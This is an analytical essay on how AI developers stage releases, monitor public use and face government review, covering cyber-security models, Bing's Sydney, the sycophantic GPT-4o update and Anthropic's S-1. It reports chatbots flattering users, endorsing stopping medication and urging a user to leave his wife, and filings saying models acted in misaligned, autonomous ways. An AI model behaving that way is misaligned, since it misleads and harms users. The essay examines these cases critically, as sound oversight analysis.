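In November, OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI first released it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for advanced security work, and planned to give all approved Red customers access over the following weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. The same day, OpenAI opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to every Red customer.

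OpenAI's researchers had already used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as serious. They had also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. So the public can get some of a dangerous model's benefits before anyone outside the company uses it.

### How close these releases came to a controlled test

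None of the four releases had all five features of a controlled test: a question, a defined group, someone monitoring the results, a rule for stopping and a way to undo the test's effects.

| Mark of a controlled test | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Fable and Mythos | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated question | Would people misuse it, and could others detect its text? | Could defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models? | None reported | None for the separate stages |
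| Defined group | Four research partners; anyone for the published versions | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Approved users for Mythos; anyone for Fable | Chosen testers for the full hacking functions; a much wider group for the rest |
| Monitoring | Public forums and partners' studies | Partners' reports | Automatic checks for patterns of misuse | Automatic checks that can stop a task |
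| Stopping rule | Misuse would affect the timing, but no threshold | No general release without strong safeguards, which Anthropic did not define | None reported | None for the rollout as a whole |
| Reversibility | None once people had downloaded a version | Anthropic could end access | Anthropic can end access | OpenAI can end access |

Mythos Preview came closest, because Anthropic knew exactly who had it and why. GPT-2 had the best research programme, but OpenAI could not take back any version it had published. Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Anthropic could close a partner's account, but the partner would still know about the flaws it had found.

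The missing stopping rules would be fairly easy to write. Suppose Heron's developer will not widen access if serious faults occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations or more. It could decide to collect 100,000 conversations and widen access only if it finds four faults or fewer. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, it would expect ten faults, and Heron would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, Heron would pass about 95 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the faults are independent and that somebody notices them.

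The developer could publish that rule before the stage began, and everyone could then see whether the developer had followed it. Such a rule would also partly meet van de Poel's condition that someone be able and willing to stop an experiment, though a company could still ignore the rule unless the law required it to comply.

### Who gets in, and when

Each company picked its own early users. This may be reasonable, since the company knows the model and can check a partner's security. But early access may also be the start of a commercial relationship. OpenAI, for example, regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Testers who hope to be invited back also have a reason not to disclose bad results.

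*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. The board could include people a company would overlook, and testers would not fear losing access for reporting something unflattering. The proposal seems sound for researchers and auditors. For a model like Mythos, the board would also need enough security expertise to avoid giving access to the wrong people.

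Early access also gives its holders an advantage. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, so the 200 organisations with access in June were a tiny fraction of them. Many others gained indirectly, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, but a small company that writes its own software got no such help.

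The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's figures from August partly support this complaint. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that in a test of advanced requests, such as finding ways around a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent for ordinary users and 2 per cent for approved Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered through Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent.

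The comparison is a little unfair to Blue, because OpenAI intended it for reviewing code and repairing flaws, not for building attacks. But defenders often have to build an attack to prove a flaw is real. Red customers can do that work after OpenAI has checked their identity, secured their accounts and obtained legal assurances about how they will use the model.

The dates of the stages also suggest that developers did not always base them on evidence. Solaiman describes staged release as happening over a predetermined period, and says serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that on 1 September OpenAI declined to say when Astra would be widely available. The rollout began two days later. If the next group did get access within days, OpenAI could have spotted common faults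 and annoying filters, but is unlikely to have seen slow changes in how people work.

A fixed date can be reasonable. Drug trials have planned end dates too, but researchers decide beforehand what they will measure by then. If a developer sets only a date and the evidence is still unclear when it arrives, the developer will have trouble explaining why it should wait longer.

### Why open weights end the staging

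A developer can't return to an earlier stage of release once it has published a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies. OpenAI therefore released GPT-2 in stages by model size, so that after publishing one version it could still withhold the next.

The developer may also lose control of a release through a leak. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A stage that depends on secrecy therefore lasts only as long as the developer's security holds, and every extra partner with a copy makes a leak more likely.

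Competitors also limit how much time a staged release provides. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall, though the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

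If open models' four-month lag also held for hacking, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived in early August. Nearly half of that time had passed before Anthropic admitted the second group of partners. A staged release as slow as GPT-2's would have continued for five months after anyone could download an equally capable model.

Wider access may shorten the lag. A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic says distillation happens on an industrial scale. Competitors have fewer opportunities to do it when access is limited to a small group of vetted partners than when the service is public, so limited access may provide a little more time than the average lag suggests.

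The value of that time depends on how much defenders can do with it. Suppose the partners have found 10,000 serious flaws and the software's maintainers can repair 1,500 a month. After four months, 4,000 flaws remain for anyone with an equally capable open model to find. Giving the model to more partners would mostly uncover more flaws, so the developer would do better to pay for more people to check and repair the ones already on the list.

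## General release: what observation of public use reveals

A staged release ends when anyone can use the system. OpenAI has long argued that this step makes AI safer because developers learn things from public use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. Several general releases have since tested that argument.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

By March 2022, OpenAI had been selling access to its language model GPT-3 for almost two years. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse*, it reported that it had worried about disinformation campaigns but had also caught people using the model for things it had not expected, such as advertising dubious medical products. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and asked users for feedback.

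In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" and argued that gradual change gives people and institutions time to adapt. In April, the company's *Our Approach to AI Safety* said that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

OpenAI made one claim about what developers learn and another about how society adapts. Whether the second is true depends on the pace of releases. A school that writes rules for one chatbot in September may find its pupils using a much more capable one by January.

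Mollen supports the claim about learning, pointing out that laboratory tests may not measure what they are supposed to measure. In forecasts, dramatic but unlikely dangers can distract people from duller, more realistic ones. OpenAI's experience with medical advertising fits that description.

But this argument justifies releasing a system to everyone only if the faults are hard to find any other way and the developer corrects them before they do much harm.

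### Bing's long conversations

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, for its search engine Bing, and began admitting people from a waiting list. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for about two hours. It called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Microsoft reported on 15 February that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. It also said it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for entertainment. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

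That may be true of how people chose to use the chatbot, but it is much less convincing about the fault. For $30,000, Microsoft could have paid 500 people $30 an hour to talk to the chatbot for two hours each, which would almost certainly have revealed a fault that occurred in 1 per cent of long conversations. Microsoft also had a warning in November 2022, when a user on its own support forum described a test version of Sydney as rude. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, drew attention to this complaint.

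Microsoft acted quickly once the stories spread. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, and a few days later it relaxed the limits slightly. The limits were crude, since they also cut off long conversations that were going well.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter people and tell them what they wanted to hear. Users posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business ideas and supported a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong a few days later in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

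OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. The update did well in offline evaluations, which don't involve the public, and in an A/B test, in which the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

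The A/B test could not have caught the fault, because people often enjoy flattery. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 positive ratings out of 100 and a more flattering version gets 68. The company would conclude that the new version was better, and a larger test would only make it more confident. This illustrates Mollen's point about tests that measure the wrong thing.

General release revealed within three days that the update was bad, but it mainly showed that OpenAI had not measured a known fault. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy in language models since at least 2023, and OpenAI admitted that its checks before release included no test for it. The company could have asked the model to comment on a few hundred terrible plans and counted how often the model approved.

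OpenAI promised to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is imperfect, and to let some users volunteer to test new versions early. These sensible changes bring the process closer to a staged release with consent, which OpenAI could have used from the start.

Withdrawing a three-day-old update was fairly easy, but when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected to losing the older model that the company soon restored it for paying customers. The longer people have used a model, therefore, the harder it may be for a developer to withdraw it, even if it still runs on the developer's computers.

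### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 to developers and paying subscribers, and opened it to people with free accounts within days. It called the model "experimental". It had not published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests.

Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety but had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She described such releases as a limited way to gather feedback before the full launch. But by then, anyone with a Google account could use the model. Google published the card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and some experts complained that it had too little safety information. Google removed the experimental and preview labels in June.

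Google's delay was short, and there is no sign that the missing card hurt anyone. But people who take part in an experiment normally receive more information than ordinary customers, and here Google used the label "experimental" as a reason to give users less.

Labels like this are also a poor guide to how many people can use a model. OpenAI's "research preview" of ChatGPT was open to anyone who signed up, while Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Labels would be more useful if developers used them to state what they want to find out, when the trial ends and which safety tests are unfinished.

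### Distress that only a large service can count

Some facts about an AI system can be learned only through mass use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The service had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent is roughly 1.2 million people and 0.07 per cent is roughly 560,000.

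A laboratory trial with 1,000 volunteers would on average include only one or two people in the first group and probably none in the second. It might also turn away people at risk. OpenAI therefore learned from public use how many people in crisis its safeguards had to serve, which a small trial could hardly have shown.

In response to this finding, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to rewrite and assess the model's answers. It reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. These are the company's own measurements, and it warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the estimates considerably.

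The percentages do not show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. People in crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and for some it may be the only place where they mention it. According to a US government survey, more than 1 per cent of adults make a suicide plan in a given year, but that figure is not directly comparable with a weekly one for ChatGPT's users worldwide. OpenAI's records also contain no matching group of people who never used ChatGPT. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, but the percentages cannot show whether those deaths were part of a wider pattern.

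### A trial with consent, two years after release

In March 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had recruited 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal tasks or anything the person liked. That produced nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as use that a person struggles to control.

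The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among the heaviest users. People who had to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, though they tended to depend on the chatbot less. Because people were randomly assigned to each version, these comparisons are reasonably good evidence of cause and effect.

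In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, spend less time with others and depend on it more. This finding received much of the attention, but it is weaker evidence because participants chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier.

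The trial shows that such effects can be studied in a controlled way, with about 1,000 volunteers over a month. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years when the results appeared, and that delay is hard to excuse for voice. In August 2024, OpenAI had warned in GPT-4o's safety document that a humanlike voice might lead people to rely on the model emotionally. It extended the new voice feature to paying subscribers the next month. It could have run the trial first and released the feature a little later.

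A trial before release would still have missed effects that take years to appear, but it would have given OpenAI a baseline and a reason to monitor the heaviest users from the start.

### How developers monitor a released system

Trials of this kind are rare, and between them developers rely on post-release monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence while the public uses the system. Each of the usual monitoring methods has a weakness.

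| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Which answers people like | Most people never rate, and flattery scores well |
| A/B tests | Whether a change alters ratings or use | They are often short and record only what the developer chose to measure |
| Classifiers, which automatically flag messages | How often a known problem occurs | They raise false alarms and miss problems that nobody has described |
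| Grouping similar conversations | Patterns that nobody was looking for | A model has to interpret the conversations, and rare cases drop out |
| Reports from users, doctors and journalists | Harm that happens after the conversation ends | Nobody knows how many cases go unreported |

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use a grouping tool called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and one laboratory each at Stanford and Oxford. The two laboratories each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude's website and app, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

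The researchers wrote a fixed list of questions, such as what the user was trying to do and whether Claude ever disagreed with the user. Claude read each conversation and answered the questions. Software then grouped similar answers, and Claude wrote a description of each group. The researchers received the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations. They could test their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

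Anthropic could ask for changes only to protect privacy or confidential information, to remove information that would help people misuse Claude, or to correct inaccuracies. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. The groups that Anthropic withheld or edited covered 4.28 per cent of the conversations for Stanford, 3.85 per cent for Oxford and 2.96 per cent for METR. When a group described misuse, Anthropic says it removed only the details of how people had got round its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

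These terms are much better than trusting a company's own summary. Still, Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on what to share. The samples excluded business customers, so the pilot could not show what happens when an employer uses Claude on its staff or on job applicants.

The tool also limits what anyone can learn about harm because, to protect privacy, it drops any group with too few conversations or users. Suppose the minimum were 20 conversations, and a dangerous kind of medical advice appeared once in 50,000. The sample would contain about five cases, and the researchers would see none of them. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, even though specialists at Imperial College London failed to identify users from the results in two weeks of trying. Higher minimums would better protect privacy but hide more of the rare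 failures that general release is supposed to reveal.

The tool can also exaggerate harm. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the tool will report a fault in every one, however trivial. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable" and warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation.

Each study also draws a new random sample from a set period, so researchers cannot follow one person over several months. METR's sample spanned the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare use before and after, but a change might reflect new users or a new kind of work instead of the model. To find out whether a year of use makes people lonelier, researchers would have to ask the same people more than once, with their consent.

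### Whether Anthropic's customers are test subjects

*Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, published in The New Republic on 9 November 2026, drew on Anthropic's own S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. The article concluded that Anthropic treats its regular consumers as part of its sales strategy and as "test subjects in a massive public health experiment".

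Anthropic told investors that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". According to The New Republic, it also warned that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. In *Our Approach to AI Safety*, OpenAI had presented this limit on what can be learned before release as a reason to release models, whereas Anthropic's S-1 filing presents it as a financial risk.

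Other accounts of the filing agree. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* mentions the AI's possible influence on people at risk of suicide and on children who get around the minimum age of 18.

But such warnings are weak evidence that harm is occurring. Companies list almost anything that might hurt their shareholders, partly so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding it. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls these filings mostly boilerplate, though he thinks Anthropic's understates the danger. The warnings do show that Anthropic cannot rule out these harms.

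The first risk factor is stronger evidence because it describes past behaviour. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes the filing's statement that the company's models have already behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", including by taking harmful actions that nobody requested. The filing also includes a useful result of monitoring, Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably included other AI companies that trained their models on Claude's answers.

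Some of the context in The New Republic's article is less well supported. It cites a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 as a sign that Anthropic badly needs paying customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* confirms the figure, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because Anthropic's shares rose in value, which forced the company to revalue notes convertible into shares. The business itself brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

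Anthropic is nevertheless under pressure to sell. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company's amended filing of 2 November showed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, far more than the $475 billion in computing agreements that The New Republic mentions. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

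The article also contrasts Anthropic with Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that an independent trust will generally elect most of the directors. But a company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. According to the filing, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. These people presumably include users, but a duty to weigh their interests is much weaker than a duty to ask for their consent or to prove that the product is safe.

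The magazine calls consumers "test subjects", while the filing calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home will recommend it at work. "Test subjects" is partly fair, because Anthropic does not know the effects of its product and studies how people use it. But the phrase is also misleading, because nobody runs the release as a controlled test. If a customer slowly becomes more isolated while using Claude, no researcher is there to notice. The article's stronger point is that Anthropic has warned its investors that it is uncertain about these effects, and should warn its users as clearly.

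### What public use leaves uncertain

Even a developer with perfect records would find it hard to separate a chatbot's effects from existing differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 are lonely, and half of them sign up for Heron, the hypothetical model, but only a quarter of the other residents do. Heron then has 2,750 users, and 18 per cent of them are lonely, compared with 7 per cent of the people who did not sign up. This difference makes Heron look harmful even though it has not made anyone lonelier.

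The error can also favor the product. If people who have a bad experience close their accounts, the remaining users will look happier each month, and the developer may take this as proof that the product helps.

A developer could partly address this problem by withholding a new feature from a random tenth of its users for a few months and comparing the two groups. Companies already do this to find out whether a change increases use. Measuring loneliness or dependence would require surveys as well as records, and people should be able to refuse. Developers have good reason to run the comparison early. Once a product is everywhere, a comparison group would be difficult to find because people without the feature could use a competitor's chatbot instead.

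General release also puts every user at risk while the developer is still learning. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Giving the update to 1 per cent of them first would have reached about 5 million people, surely enough for somebody to post screenshots of the flattery. OpenAI would probably have learned the same lesson with a hundredth of the exposure. Bing's fault likewise came to light during a limited release, while Microsoft was still admitting people from a waiting list.

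Observing the whole public is most justified for estimating how many people are in a particular situation, as OpenAI did with distress, or for learning how a system changes schools and jobs once nearly everyone has it. But these effects are the slowest to appear and the hardest to reverse. The product stays on sale while the evidence is inconclusive, so a developer has little commercial reason to pay for a study that might show harm. Anthropic, for example, can continue selling Claude while telling investors that it does not fully understand how regular use affects people and is still studying the question.

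## Government review and the power to stop a release

Developers have mostly decided for themselves when to release a model, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an order on AI that expressly avoided creating a licence.

The ways to review or stop a release differ in who must show what, to whom, and what happens to the model if nobody shows anything.

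| Instrument | Who must show what | To whom | If nobody shows anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody, though a developer may offer its model for testing | Government agencies | Release |
| Export-control order on Fable 5 | Developer, by a standard that officials have not published | Government officials | The model stays off the market |
| Amodei's June essay | Developer, that the model meets high safety standards | A regulator like the FAA | No release |
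| Anthropic's October draft bill | Government, that a disaster is imminent | A federal judge | Release |
| White House accord | Company, that it has kept its commitments | Its own board and auditor | Release |
| EU AI Act | Developer, whatever the Commission asks for; Commission, that a restriction is needed | Commission, with appeal to the EU's courts | Release, with possible fines |

### The order of 2 June

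The government was already testing some models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements. The agreements were all voluntary. By that month CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

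Some officials wanted to go further and spoke of an "FDA for AI". In late May Trump was about to sign an order on frontier models, but he cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the US lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June was nearly identical but cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

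The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer may also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

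The 30 days come before release to those other partners, not to the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

The benchmark measures whether a model is powerful enough to review, but the order sets no standard for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so if Heron were good at biology but poor at hacking, it would not qualify for review.

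On paper, a developer can release a model by default, without having to show anything first. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new law. But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a compulsory system would need a government benchmark of this kind, so the order created part of the system it says it does not authorise.

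### Two models held back within a month

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A company that lets anyone sign up cannot easily tell which users are foreign. LawAI, a legal research institute, said the order in practice required Anthropic to revoke public access entirely.

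Vetted cybersecurity organisations got Mythos 5 back first, which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the models. The public got Fable back after about 18 days.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and Sam Altman called it "bad news". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

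OpenAI could in theory have refused, since it had received a request, not an order. But the government had just shown what it could do to a company whose release it disliked. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the export controls worked as an implicit threat to every later model. That seems right, although the think tank also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

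Both interventions came before the agencies had finished the framework that the June order required, so officials could not have been enforcing the framework's rules.

### Dean Ball's case against licensing without a standard

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government had created an involuntary licensing system in which nobody knew how to get a licence. Ball had contributed to the AI Action Plan while working in Trump's White House. He states that the post is not an official or unofficial view of OpenAI, which suggests he has a tie to the company. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also published the post on 26 June, the day OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6.

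Ball called the administration's security concerns serious and said he had raised them himself while working there. But he complained that officials did not know what safeguards would satisfy them, so they would refuse every request for a general release until somebody wrote a standard. He doubted that they could write a good one soon. CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period, and senior officials had dismissed its new head within days.

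His prediction was too pessimistic, since the government allowed the release of both models within weeks, before it had finished its framework. But approving them this way strengthens his complaint about unknown requirements. The public still cannot tell what either company did to get approval, so the next developer can't learn much from their experience.

Ball also argued that delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. Suppose Heron cost $2 billion to train and will bring in $500 million a month for six months, then almost nothing. Ignoring running costs, a one-month hold would halve the developer's profit from $1 billion to $500 million if its competitors released on schedule. If the government held every comparable model for the same month, each developer would lose much less. An unpredictable hold on one company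 at a time is therefore worse for developers than a fixed wait for all.

Ball also argues that developers need large-scale use to improve their safeguards. Fable's filters were very restrictive, and he thought public use would have let Anthropic adjust them quickly. The argument is plausible for filters that block too much, though a limited preview would begin to reveal the same problem. It is much weaker as a reason to release a model whose safeguards let too much through.

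### The administration's reasons

The administration has tried to meet two conflicting aims. The June order treats advanced AI as a national security matter that requires coordinated action, but it also promises not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Voluntary review was a compromise. In Fable's case, the government acted over a reported vulnerability, and LawAI notes that people disagree about how serious it was.

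Sacks had left his White House post by August but still objected to a formal regulator. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would create long waits and handicap the United States against China. The warning about China deserves weight, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) made a similar point about the limits the administration had already imposed. But the lack of a regulator had not prevented waits, since Anthropic and OpenAI had by then already had to wait for approval.

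Officials also defended keeping the rules private. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework as a whole. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Hiding the benchmark makes sense because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. But this doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework. Examiners keep exam questions secret, but still tell candidates who must sit the exam, how long marking takes and how to appeal.

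### The framework that the agencies produced

The administration had finished the framework by 3 August and discussed it with companies the next day. It decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished.

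Because the government has kept its AI rulebook private, the best account of its contents comes from people who have seen or heard about it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the rulebook reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define either condition. Developers may submit a model, as close to its finished form as possible, for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies.

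Submitting a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant, but the review then comes after the company has trained the model and perhaps used it internally for months. During the review, the government would reportedly hold the model in a secure setting and limit its use by the developer's staff. This would partly address internal deployment, but only for the weeks the review lasts.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. If so, it reviews only releases that a company can reverse, since nobody can reverse the release of open weights. It also leaves out the Chinese open models that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most, though their developers would have had little reason to volunteer for review. Some makers of open models are unhappy about the exclusion because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

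OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that they wanted to continue A/B testing during development without government interference. Nobody outside the process knows whether the final version allows this. If OpenAI tried a new model on 1 per cent of its 1.2 billion weekly users, 12 million people would be using it before the review ended. A rule exempting such tests would need to limit how many members of the public could take part.

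Critics from different political camps object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to run any review, so that the public can see and question it. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of abuse, in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but the secrecy would make it hard to find out.

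### From Amodei's aircraft to Anthropic's judge

On 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department acted against his company, Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs and proposed regulation modelled on the FAA. Developers would have to put frontier models through technical testing and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards. If the comparison with aircraft holds, Heron could not be released, because its weapons trial was inconclusive.

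Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) set out a more detailed policy the same month. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An outside evaluator would then review their assessment.

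Anthropic offered lawmakers a range of options for blocking unsafe models. Under one of them, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases for any of four reasons:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

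Only the last reason involves evidence of danger. If a developer gave evaluators too little access to Heron, the agency could seek a ban without proving that Heron was dangerous, which puts a burden on the developer. But one of the optional limits on the agency would stop it from acting on its own risk assessment. If Heron's evaluators had enough time and the trial was still inconclusive, none of the four reasons would apply and the developer could release the model. The framework is therefore already weaker than what the essay proposes.

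Anthropic's October draft bill is weaker still, at least as journalists have described it. The developer would produce much of the evidence, but the Commerce Department could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The thresholds for catastrophic risk are fairly standard. Anthropic's June framework recommended a definition in line with California's SB 53, which uses more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US bills generally set the threshold at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

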